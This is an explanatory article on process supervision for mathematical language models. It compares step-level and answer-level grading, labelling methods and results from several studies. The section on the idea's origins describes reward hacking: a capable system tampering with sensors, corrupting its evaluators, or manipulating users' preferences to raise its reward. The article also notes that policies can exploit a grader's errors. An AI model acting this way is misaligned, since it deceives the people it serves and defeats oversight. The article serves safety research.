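# Process supervision: grading the reasoning steps of mathematical AI models

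## What is process supervision, and how does it differ from grading the answer?

Process supervision is a way of training AI models with feedback on each step of a written solution. The usual alternative, outcome supervision, gives feedback only on the final result. Process supervision is like a teacher marking a student's working instead of just the answer. Research comparing the two mainly involves large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Much of it uses mathematics, where a program can check the answer and solutions are already written line by line.

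The two kinds of grading can disagree about the same solution. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI laboratory DeepMind, gives an example. Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model correctly multiplied three by two to get six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and answered 12. The multiplication and the answer are correct, but the reason given for the multiplication is nonsense. Grading only the answer would mark this solution correct, but someone checking the steps carefully would reject it. The researchers deliberately chose a bad example, and it came from a model that had been rewarded in training only for correct final answers.

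In this literature, a step is one unit of a solution that a grader can judge by itself, usually a line or a sentence. The reasoning trace is the whole sequence of steps that a model writes on the way to its answer. Uesato and colleagues report two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems that the model answers wrongly. Trace error is the share of solutions with a correct answer that contain at least one wrong step. If a model answers 80 of 100 problems correctly, and 8 of those 80 solutions contain a wrong step, its final-answer error is 20% and its trace error is 10%. Trace error deliberately excludes solutions with wrong answers, since an answer key easily catches those but misses wrong steps that lead to a right answer. A pupil who uses the model as a tutor would then learn from those wrong steps.

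Two problem sets come up often. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company OpenAI, released GSM8K, which contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, which contains 12,500 high-school competition problems, each with a final answer that a program can check by exact match.

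### The model that writes and the model that grades

The policy is the model being trained to write solutions. A reward model is a second model that scores all or part of a solution. It is usually a language model too, with some extra training in scoring.

Cobbe and colleagues had a model generate 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the mark. They called this second model a verifier; later papers call it an outcome reward model (ORM). They knew the marks were imperfect, because some solutions reached the right answer through flawed reasoning and were still marked right. A process reward model (PRM) is trained on marks for the individual steps instead.

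Both an ORM and a PRM can return a score after every step, and the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues made a prediction after every token, the word-sized fragment in which language models process text. The two differ in their training labels. For the face-mask solution, an ORM's labels are "correct" from beginning to end because the final answer, 12, is right. Uesato and colleagues labelled each step for their PRM by whether everything up to that point was correct, so they would label the first line correct and both the second line and the final answer incorrect. Halfway through a solution, an ORM's score therefore estimates whether the final answer will be right, while a PRM's score estimates whether all the steps so far are correct.

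Step labels also give the reward model more information about a failure than outcome labels do. If a ten-step solution has a mistake in the ninth step, the outcome label marks the whole solution wrong, and the reward model has to infer from many such cases where the mistake usually lies. This is the problem of credit assignment, which means finding which steps are responsible for a result. A step label identifies the ninth step directly. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argue in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, another OpenAI study, that the difference matters most on hard problems, where nearly every sampled solution contains a mistake and marking it "wrong" therefore provides little information.

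*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes discriminative PRMs, which return a number directly, from generative PRMs, which write out a check of the step before giving a verdict. A generative PRM's score is often the probability it assigns to the word "yes" relative to "no".

### Three uses of a step grade

The simplest use of a reward model is to choose among finished solutions. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N solutions to a problem and the program keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Cobbe and colleagues normally used 100 solutions, and Lightman and colleagues used up to 1,860. More samples do not always help. With the smaller of the two verifiers that Cobbe and colleagues studied, results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. They attributed the decline to the search finding wrong solutions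 that the verifier scores highly.

A grader can also guide a search while the solution is still incomplete. The policy proposes several next steps, the PRM scores them, and the program continues from the best one, or from the best few in beam search. This lets the program drop bad steps before building on them. But in early experiments, Uesato and colleagues found that choosing each step with a reward model led to a final-answer error one to two percentage points higher than ranking whole solutions.

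Reinforcement learning, unlike selection and search, changes the policy. The policy writes a solution, the solution receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes well-rewarded text more probable and badly rewarded text less probable. Whether a solution counts as well rewarded is usually relative. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as widely used for reasoning models. In GRPO, the policy writes a group of solutions to one problem, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of four solutions are right and earn 1, and the other two earn 0, the right ones get a weight of +1 and the wrong ones −1. When only the answer is rewarded, that +1 applies to every token of a right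 solution, so the claim about two days in a day gets the same weight as the sound line before it. Rewarding individual steps lets the algorithm weight the two lines differently.

The uses can be combined, with search producing the training data. In one training run, Uesato and colleagues had the policy propose 96 candidates for each next step, kept the one with the highest PRM score, and repeated this until the solution was complete. They then trained the policy to imitate the resulting traces.

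Results about PRMs may concern either choosing among solutions or training the model that writes them. Lightman and colleagues used step labels to train only the grader and left their solution-writing model fixed, so their results measure how well a PRM picks among finished solutions. The solution-writing model received no rewards for correct steps, although a reader could easily think it had, because OpenAI's announcement of the same work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning". A grader that selects well may still be a poor source of rewards, because in reinforcement learning the model being trained keeps changing in response to the grader's scores, including the mistaken ones.

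### The presented solution and the reasoning before it

The models in these early studies wrote only a solution. Current reasoning models typically write a long stretch of private reasoning first, in which they may try an approach, drop it and go back to repair an earlier line. They then write the solution that they present to the user. Yang and colleagues use one symbol for the reasoning and another for the answer, and automatic answer-checking covers only the answer.

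A step grader can check either a model's presented solution or its private reasoning. A false line is a defect in a presented solution, but in private reasoning it may have been a sensible thing to try if the model catches it a few lines later. For short solutions, Uesato and colleagues labelled every step after the first major mistake as incorrect. Applied to private reasoning, that rule would mark every later step as incorrect, even after the model had repaired the mistake. Good results for step grading on short, tidy solutions are therefore limited evidence of how well it works on long, exploratory ones.

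Uesato and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning need not represent its internal reasoning, most of which happens in the activations of the neural network. Process supervision grades the written steps, so the grades do not show whether those steps are a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

### From step scores to one solution score

A PRM scores each step, but best-of-N needs one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues define a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, and compute it by multiplying the step scores. The product equals that probability if each step score is the probability that the step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct. The other common rule uses the lowest step score, on the view that an argument is only as good as its weakest step.

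| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| B | twelve steps at 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| C | four steps at 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

Solution A has one doubtful step, and both rules rank it last. The minimum ranks B above C because every step of B scores higher than any step of C. The product ranks C above B because B has twelve steps at 0.95, and each one takes another 5% off the running score. The number of steps depends partly on layout, since a model can write the same algebra on four lines or on eight. Spreading the work over more lines lowers the product unless the PRM gives every line a score of 1, but it doesn't lower the minimum unless a line scores below the current worst.

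Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the product is slightly biased against longer solutions, but this hardly mattered in their experiment. Their human labellers could mark ambiguous steps as neutral, so the team tested both the product and the minimum, each with neutral steps counted first as good and then as bad. When the team used these four rules to pick the best of 1,860 solutions per problem, the picks were correct for between 77.4% and 78.2% of 500 MATH test problems, a difference of four problems. The product with neutral steps counted as good did best, and the team used it for the rest of the study.

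### Where the idea came from

The argument for supervising process was first an argument about safety, and it applied well beyond mathematics. In the essay "Supervise process, not outcomes", Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought (2022) contrast systems that people tune until the results look good with systems made of parts whose roles people understand. They point out that astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its modules and deployment plan were well understood, even though there was no record of near-identical telescopes to go by.

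In their essay, Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for preferring to supervise process. First, some important tasks, such as forecasting the long-term consequences of a vaccine, offer no outcomes to learn from, or offer them decades too late. Second, where outcomes do exist, a system can game the way they are measured. A sufficiently capable system might find it easier to tamper with the sensors, or to corrupt the institutions that evaluate its work, than to do the job well. Researchers call this general problem reward hacking, meaning that a system raises its reward without doing the task any better. Stuhlmüller and Byun describe process supervision as "safety by construction". But they acknowledge that training a whole system end to end on a metric will almost always give a better score on that metric, and that in computer vision and language processing, more structured systems had already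 lost to end-to-end ones.

The essay thanks Jonathan Uesato for discussions, and he was a lead author of the DeepMind study that appeared that November. As far as Uesato and colleagues knew, theirs was the first empirical paper to discuss the distinction. They also made the worry about tampering more concrete. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction has an incentive to nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead grade each action on its own merits, a later shift in their preferences doesn't increase the reward for the action that caused it. Lightman and colleagues cite the essay when they call process supervision "inherently safer". Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, also took up the idea, though he credits the researcher Paul Christiano as his main source. According to *Thoughts on process based supervision*, the idea is now also called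 MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Grading lines of algebra tests only a small part of what Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed, which was to break long tasks into pieces that people can understand and to supervise each piece. Most of the difficulty is in breaking up the task, and a school mathematics problem hardly requires that. Mathematics is also an easy case. Uesato and colleagues expect the two kinds of feedback to agree more closely there than in other fields, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas manipulating a user may well raise the satisfaction score. A PRM is also only a learned approximation of human judgement, and a policy trained against it can learn to exploit its errors, much as Stuhlmüller and Byun feared that systems would exploit measures of outcomes.

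## Who decides whether a step is good, and by what standard?

A PRM learns to predict the labels in its training data, so what its scores mean depends on how people or programs produced those labels. Papers on process supervision usually call good steps "correct", but they use at least three standards. Under validity, a step is good if it is true and follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Under likelihood, it is good if a model continuing from it will probably reach the right answer. Under progress, it is good if it makes the right answer more likely than it was before.

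### Validity, likelihood and progress

Let Q(h) be the probability that a given model, continuing from the first h steps of a solution, finishes with the correct answer. The three standards then score step h as follows:

- validity = 1 if step h is true and follows from what came before, and 0 otherwise
- likelihood = Q(h)
- progress = Q(h) − Q(h − 1)

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) takes the formulas for likelihood and progress from reinforcement learning, where researchers call a step's progress its "advantage".

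The standards can disagree. Suppose a model has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20 and gets the right answer, 210, in 80% of attempts. The table lists four possible first steps, with invented but plausible percentages.

| First step | Valid? | Likelihood after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We need to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20." | Yes | 80% | 0 |
| "Pair 1 with 20, 2 with 19 and so on. Each pair adds to 21." | Yes | 95% | +15 points |
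| "Add the numbers one at a time, starting with 1 + 2 = 3." | Yes | 60% | −20 points |
| "By the formula n(n + 1)/2, the sum is 20 × 22 / 2." | No | 85% | +5 points |

Restating the question is valid and leaves the likelihood high, but it makes no progress. Adding the numbers one at a time is also valid, but it gives the model nineteen chances to make a mistake. The last step is false, since the formula gives 20 × 21 / 2, but it helps a model that remembers the formula and corrects the arithmetic on the next line.

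A likelihood score mixes the quality of a step with the quality of the position it started from. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with a beam search that has two partial solutions to extend. A step from the more promising one lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points, and a step from the other raises it by 20. A search that ranks by likelihood keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one, because the solution with the harmful step is still more likely to succeed.

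Likelihood and progress depend on which model continues the solution, but validity doesn't. A very strong model succeeds from almost any position and a very weak one fails from almost any, so with either, nearly every step shows zero progress. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a separate model, the "prover", whose success rate differs noticeably between the better and worse steps of the model they want to improve. They prefer progress to validity because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to an answer. This is a good reason if the aim is to find answers efficiently, but a weaker one if somebody, such as a pupil, has to rely on the working.

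### Human labellers and their instructions

No program can reliably check whether a reasoning step written in ordinary language is valid, although proof assistants can check proofs written in a formal language. People therefore provided the first step labels for PRMs.

Uesato and colleagues showed each annotator a problem, the reference solution from GSM8K and a solution by their model, and asked them to identify the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained an incorrect statement or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. A valid step could therefore count as a major mistake if it led to a dead end.

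The team spent its small budget on problems where the model's most common answer was wrong. It gave 20% of the solutions to more than one annotator, then dropped the work of annotators who often disagreed with the others. It also dropped problems that annotators flagged as ambiguous. These cuts removed about a fifth of the data and left 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels.

Even on grade-school arithmetic, careful readers disagreed about which steps were wrong. To measure trace error, Uesato and colleagues had more than one person check 200 solutions from each model that reached the right answer. For the model with the lowest trace error, at least one rater found a mistake in 6.8% of the solutions, but the two raters never found one in the same solution. The reported trace error of 3.4% is the average of 6.8% and zero. Small differences in trace error between good models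 may therefore be due to disagreement among raters as much as to differences in the models' reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues did not give their labellers reference solutions, to avoid biasing them towards one path. They did give them the correct final answer, which sometimes helps labellers resolve their own misunderstandings. It also means that a labeller who sees a solution end in the wrong answer knows there is a mistake to find.

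The labels were collected in two phases. In phase 1, labellers judged several alternatives for each next step, and could write their own step if all were bad. The solution then continued from one of the good steps. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that made little progress, and the labels were repetitive. This phase produced only about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the final dataset.

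In phase 2, labellers read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. The team mostly showed them solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that had a wrong final answer, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. The team collected labels in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds. Only 13.2% of the phase 2 solutions ended correctly, although 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct. The full PRM800K dataset contains 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remain after removing the quality-control labels and the steps that labellers could not complete.

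Stopping at the first negative step made the comparison with outcome supervision simpler. Both kinds of label then give the same information about a correct solution, and for a wrong one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Stopping there also limited the labelers' work, since a person who cannot rely on an easily checked answer has to find the first mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong.

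Before phase 2, each labeller had to label 30 screening questions and agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. A labeller could therefore start work while disagreeing with the researchers on a quarter of the test, though the 75% pass mark doesn't measure the accuracy of the dataset. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each round and removed labellers whose quality fell too far.

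Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. Lightman and colleagues describe these labels slightly differently in the main text of their paper and in the appendix. In the main text, a positive step is correct and reasonable, a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral step is ambiguous, for example a poor suggestion that is technically still valid. Under the appendix's stricter definitions, a step is negative unless it is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and all its computations are easy to verify. A step that meets those conditions is positive if it also moves towards the solution and neutral if it doesn't.

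Suppose a solution proposes to find one coefficient of (x + 1)¹⁰ by multiplying out all ten brackets, which is valid but clumsy. This step is neutral according to the example in the main text, but negative under the appendix if the labeller considers it unreasonable. OpenAI's published instructions for labellers are closer to the appendix. They require a top-rated step to be correct and verifiable, normally within about 30 seconds. Labellers were told to mark a step as bad if they would need pencil and paper to check it.

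A negative label in PRM800K does not always mean the mathematics is wrong. A correct step that compresses half a page of algebra into one line could get the same label as a false one. This is sensible if the aim is to teach models to write solutions that people can follow, but it makes a low score from a PRM trained on these labels weak evidence that a step is invalid. The labels also contain a human judgement of progress, because the appendix's distinction between positive and neutral steps depends on it. Lightman and colleagues discarded that information when they counted neutral steps as good in their solution scores.

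### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, especially for problems that few people can solve. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an automatic procedure based on likelihood. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they cut a solution off after the step and have a language model, the "completer", finish it several times. Each attempt is a rollout. A program compares the answers with the known correct answer, and the step gets one of two labels:

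- hard label = 1 if at least one rollout reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise
- soft label = the number of rollouts that reach the correct answer, divided by the total number of rollouts

Wang and colleagues used eight rollouts per step and labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They trained their PRM on the hard labels.

A hard label can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a step is valid but the remaining work is difficult, and the completer finishes it correctly only 10% of the time. The chance that all eight rollouts fail is 0.9⁸, or 43%, and when they do, the procedure marks the valid step as wrong. Now suppose a different step is false, but the completer still reaches the right answer 10% of the time, either by correcting the mistake or by chance. The chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds is 57%, and the procedure then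 marks the false step as correct.

Increasing the number of rollouts makes one error rarer and the other more common:

| Rollouts per step | Valid step marked wrong | False step marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 8 | 43% | 57% |
| 16 | 19% | 81% |
| 32 | 3% | 97% |

*Both steps lead to a correct answer in 10% of rollouts.*

Soft labels avoid the all-or-nothing decision, but with enough rollouts both steps still get the same label, 0.1, because the rollouts measure only how often the completer succeeds. In the face-mask solution, a completer that continues from "there are 2 days in a day" and the multiplication of six by two will almost certainly give the correct answer, 12, so the nonsensical step would get the highest possible label.

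Wang and colleagues checked their method against 160 steps from GSM8K that they labelled by hand. With four rollouts per step and a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. Accuracy fell with more rollouts, which they attributed to false steps that happened to lead to right answers, an explanation consistent with the right-hand column of the table. The sample was small, the problems were easy, and the completer was stronger than the 7-billion-parameter model that labelled the training data, so the accuracy of the training labels, particularly on MATH, remains uncertain. Still, rollouts did better than the earlier automatic methods the team tested, which compared each step with the steps of reference solutions and were right between 61% and 76% of the time.

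In the same tests, larger completers also produced better labels, and a completer trained without the test questions produced noticeably worse ones. The procedure therefore works best on questions the completer has already seen, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to label solutions to new problems.

Rollouts also take a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number needed with a method called OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to find the first error in a solution with a wrong answer. It starts at the middle of the solution. If any rollout from that point reaches the correct answer, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If every rollout fails, it searches the first half. For a solution with 16 steps and eight rollouts at each tested point, this takes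 about 32 rollouts instead of 128. In general, the number of rollouts grows with k log M instead of kM, where k is the number of rollouts per point and M is the number of steps.

OmegaPRM also saves its rollouts in a tree so that later searches can start from them. It prioritizes rollouts that reach a wrong answer from positions where the model usually succeeds, for much the same reason that Lightman and colleagues chose convincing wrong solutions. The method produced more than 1.5 million step labels without human labellers.

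The binary search depends on the result at each tested point being right. If the first half of a solution is valid but all eight rollouts from the midpoint fail because the problem is hard to finish from there, the search moves into the first half and misses the real mistake in the second. When every step is labelled separately, a wrong result affects only that step's label.

### AI judges and the comparison of label sources

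Another way to label steps is to have a language model read the solution and mark which steps are wrong. Like a human labeller, an AI judge is meant to judge whether each step is valid, and it doesn't need to finish the solution. But it may overlook the kinds of mistakes it would make itself.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared all three sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on rollout labels, on the verdicts of a 72-billion-parameter AI judge, and on PRM800K, then tested each PRM in two ways. The first test was ProcessBench, a benchmark in which the PRM has to find the first wrong step of a solution or recognise that there is none. It is scored by F1, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones. The second test was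 best-of-N selection, in which the PRM picks one of eight solutions and only the final answer counts.

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1, average | F1 on GSM8K problems | F1 on olympiad-level Omni-MATH problems | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

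Training on human labels gave the best average score at finding errors, with less than a third as much data. The rollouts and the AI judge labelled the same solutions, so those two methods can be compared fairly directly. The human labels covered different solutions to different problems, and some of their advantage may come from how carefully PRM800K's solutions were selected. But Wang and colleagues had earlier found that, on MATH, their rollout labels trained a better selector of solutions than PRM800K did. They suggested this was because they had four times as much data, and because PRM800K's solutions came from GPT-4 and differ from those of the open models they were grading.

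Rollout labels did best on GSM8K and much worse on Omni-MATH, as one would expect if their quality depends on whether the completer can finish the problem. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on rollouts accepted only 54% of the correct solutions, compared with 95% for the PRM trained on the AI judge's labels. That would make sense if the rollouts had marked many valid but difficult steps as wrong. However, rollout labels don't always make a grader too strict. When Zhang and colleagues trained a PRM on the original Math-Shepherd data, it accepted 95% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions and found the mistake in only 4% of the flawed ones.

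The ranking is reversed in the best-of-8 test, though the differences are small and simple majority voting, at 66.2%, beat all three PRMs. The reversal makes sense because best-of-8 rewards a PRM for picking right answers, however the solution reached them, and rollout labels estimate how likely a right answer is. A PRM that correctly rejects a right answer with flawed reasoning gains nothing in this test and may lose a point. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a PRM, which judges the current step, from a "value model", which predicts future success, and argue that training on rollouts turns a PRM into a value model. Many other papers call both PRMs.

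The distinction also affects how to combine step scores into one score for the solution. Multiplying them suits validity scores, but a likelihood score already reflects all the steps so far, so multiplying several of them penalizes a solution repeatedly for the same doubtful step. In the same study, PRMs trained on rollouts picked better solutions when the researchers used only the last step's score, whereas PRMs trained on labels from humans or the AI judge did better with the product or the minimum.

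Zhang and colleagues also tested how many of eight rollouts must succeed for a step to count as correct. Requiring more successes made the PRM worse on both tests, and the best rule was to mark a step as wrong only if every rollout failed. For their own PRMs, they combined this rule with the AI judge, keeping a solution only if both methods put the first error in the same place. This filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions above, and the resulting PRM found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. They used the same filter on a larger set to train the 7-billion-parameter PRM they eventually released, which scored 73.5 on ProcessBench.

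Keeping only the data on which the AI judge and the rollouts agree removes many of the mistakes that only one of them makes. It doesn't remove mistakes they share, and it probably also discards many valid but difficult steps, because the judge may accept such a step while the rollouts from it fail. A PRM trained on the filtered data would then be trained on few examples of these steps.

### Cheaper labels from a model's own probabilities

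Two methods from 2026 avoid human labels and most rollouts by using the probabilities that a language model assigns to particular pieces of text. This takes little compute because the model only has to process existing text.

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, measure how much a step shifts a model towards the correct answer and away from wrong ones. Let p(A) be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and p(W) the probability that it gives to a wrong one. The score of a step is:

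score = log [p(A) with the step / p(A) without it] − average of log [p(W) with the step / p(W) without it]

Suppose that a step doubles the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 20% and halves the probability of each wrong answer. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.69 − (−0.69), or about 1.4. If the step doubles the probability of every answer, right or wrong, the score is zero. The subtraction prevents a step from getting credit for merely making the model more likely to answer. Lee and colleagues use four wrong answers sampled from the model. On easy problems, where the model keeps giving the right answer, they create wrong ones by changing a sign or an operation.

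This is a version of the progress standard, since it compares the model's predictions with and without the step. It took 84% less time than rollouts and generated 98% fewer tokens, and PRMs trained on the labels did better on error-finding tests. The method still requires the correct answer, and the scores for early steps are noisy because the model can't yet predict well where the solution is going. In a second version, Lee and colleagues used rollouts for the first step and their own score for the rest, which saved 70% of the time.

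Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, do without the correct answer as well. They insert a plus sign after each step that is supposed to be correct and a minus sign after the supposed first error, and then check how probable a language model finds those signs. For example, suppose that a solution has three steps, and that the model gives the plus signs probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. The possible positions of the first error then compare as follows:

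| First error | Calculation | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.05 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.22 |

The model rates an error at step 2 as most plausible. This method is a form of AI judging when applied to one solution at a time. Gadetsky and colleagues improve on it by putting several marked solutions into one long text, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. They train a PRM to choose error positions that make the whole text probable. On ProcessBench, the trained PRM was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the same language model judging each solution separately.

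Scoring solutions together created a new problem. If every solution had its error marked at the same position, the score could become very high because the model was continuing the pattern, regardless of where the errors actually were. Gadetsky and colleagues added a correction for this. A more basic limit is that the method has no outside source of truth. The researchers note that such scores measure consistency with what the language model learned in pre-training. If the model is confidently wrong about a piece of mathematics, nothing in the training procedure will correct it. The solutions in their experiments came from PRM800K, so although the method ignored the human labels, it benefited from the work that went into choosing those solutions.

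Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, keep some human labels and make them go further. They use 20% of PRM800K together with a larger number of solutions that have only a right-or-wrong label for the outcome. They also object to the practice of stopping at the first error, because current models often repair their own mistakes. Their PRM estimates two probabilities for each step: that it breaks a valid solution, and that it repairs a broken one. The probability that the solution is valid after a step is then:

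P(valid after) = P(valid before) × (1 − break) + P(invalid before) × repair

Suppose a solution has a 95% chance of being valid. A doubtful step with a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0.1 lowers this to about 20%. If the next step corrects the mistake, with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.9, the chance rises to about 91%.

The result after the last step depends on all the earlier ones, so an outcome label can adjust the estimate for every step. PRM800K has no labels after the first negative step, so the PRM has to learn about repairs mainly from outcomes. That brings back the weakness of outcome labels, since a solution can reach the right answer with its mistake unrepaired. Gan and colleagues reduce this risk by using outcome data that an AI judge has already filtered, so their repair estimates depend partly on the judge.

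## Does grading steps work better than grading answers?

Step labels cost far more than an answer key, so they need to bring some added benefit. They might lead to more correct answers, or to sounder reasoning behind the same answers. They might also help only when a grader selects among finished solutions, and not when its scores train the policy. The two best-known experiments measured different things, which partly explains why they seem to disagree.

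### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues ran all their comparisons on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter language model. Their simplest comparison used no reward model. For outcome supervision, they showed the model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, trained it on the solutions with the right answer, and repeated this for several rounds. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions, so nobody graded the model's own steps. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and gave its most common answer.

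The two models got about the same number of answers wrong, 23.5% with outcome supervision and 22.3% with process supervision. Their reasoning differed much more. Trace error, the share of correct answers that came with faulty working, was 19.8% for the outcome-trained model and 11.4% for the one that imitated human solutions. Outcome supervision therefore taught the model to find answers about as well, using one to four tokens of human-written text per question instead of hundreds, but left more errors in its reasoning.

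The team then added reward models, first to select among the 96 solutions and then to train the policy as well.

| Starting policy | Further training rewards | Selection by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitates human solutions | None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Five examples in the prompt | Right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
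| Imitates human solutions | None | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitates human solutions | None | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Five examples in the prompt | ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitates human solutions | ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitates human solutions | PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The ORM and the PRM worked almost equally well, both for selecting solutions and as sources of reward. Selection hides some differences between the policies, though. When each policy wrote only one solution per problem, final-answer error was 31.2% after training on ORM scores and 34.4% after training on PRM scores, compared with 41.1% for the imitation model that both started from.

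The experiment didn't fully separate outcome supervision from process supervision. The team had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, so it started the PRM as a copy of the trained ORM. The two best policies also both started by imitating human solutions. The best policy that never trained on human-written steps had a final-answer error of 13.8% and a trace error of 5.5%.

The ORM's large reduction in trace error is surprising because it learns only whether the final answer is right. Uesato and colleagues checked its predictions on 913 steps and found that they agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with labels based on the final answer, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time.

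This may be partly because a solution that goes wrong on its last line has the outcome label "incorrect" on all its earlier steps, which no grader could predict from those steps alone. But the ORM also agreed more with the human labels on the last step, where the two kinds of label differ only if a solution reaches the right answer through a mistake. The researchers suspect that learning to recognize correct steps was easier for the ORM than working out the answer itself.

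The trace errors fit this explanation. Selection by the ORM reduced the imitation model's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error counts only solutions with the right answer, so a grader that checked only the answer would not be expected to favor the ones with sound reasoning. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics.

The raters' disagreements suggest that small differences in trace error mean very little. The gap between 3.4% and 3.8% amounts to less than one of the 200 solutions checked. The raters agreed on whether a solution was sound 87% of the time, but most solutions were sound, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the reported errors were also not real errors. For example, the paper prints five randomly chosen solutions with supposedly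 faulty reasoning, and in one of them the annotator had marked a blank line as a mistake.

The gap between 19.8% and 11.4% is more credible. The figures are 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater's objection is enough to count a solution as faulty, and 7.9% and 4.8% if both raters have to object. The outcome-trained model does worse by both measures, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Competition problems

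Lightman and colleagues asked the narrower question of which kind of label trains a better reward model for selecting solutions. They never used a reward model's scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results are only about reward models. They fine-tuned the solution-writing model on general mathematical text, and on some of its own correct solutions to teach it to write one step per line.

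In the main experiment, the team built both graders on GPT-4 and trained the PRM on PRM800K. With 1,860 solutions to choose from for each MATH problem, the PRM solved 78.2% of them. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM beat both by a margin that grew with the number of solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates the PRM's improvement over the ORM at about 8%. If that is a relative improvement, the ORM solved about 72% of the problems.

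The two graders had very different training data. The ORM learned from 100 random solutions per problem, about ten times as many solutions as the PRM saw. The PRM's solutions were mostly convincing failures that the team had picked out for labelling. To make a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained much smaller graders and used the large PRM in place of human labellers. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

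- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first mistake
- one label per solution from the large PRM, "correct" only if it accepted every step
- one label per solution from the answer key

Graders trained on step labels were the best at selecting solutions at every amount of data, and those trained on the answer key were the worst. An answer key marks solutions as correct even when they reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so misleading labels alone could explain the worse result. The large PRM that supplied the step labels also labeled whole solutions, and those labels avoid much of this problem. Graders trained on them still did worse than those trained on step labels, which is good evidence that knowing where the mistake is helps a grader learn.

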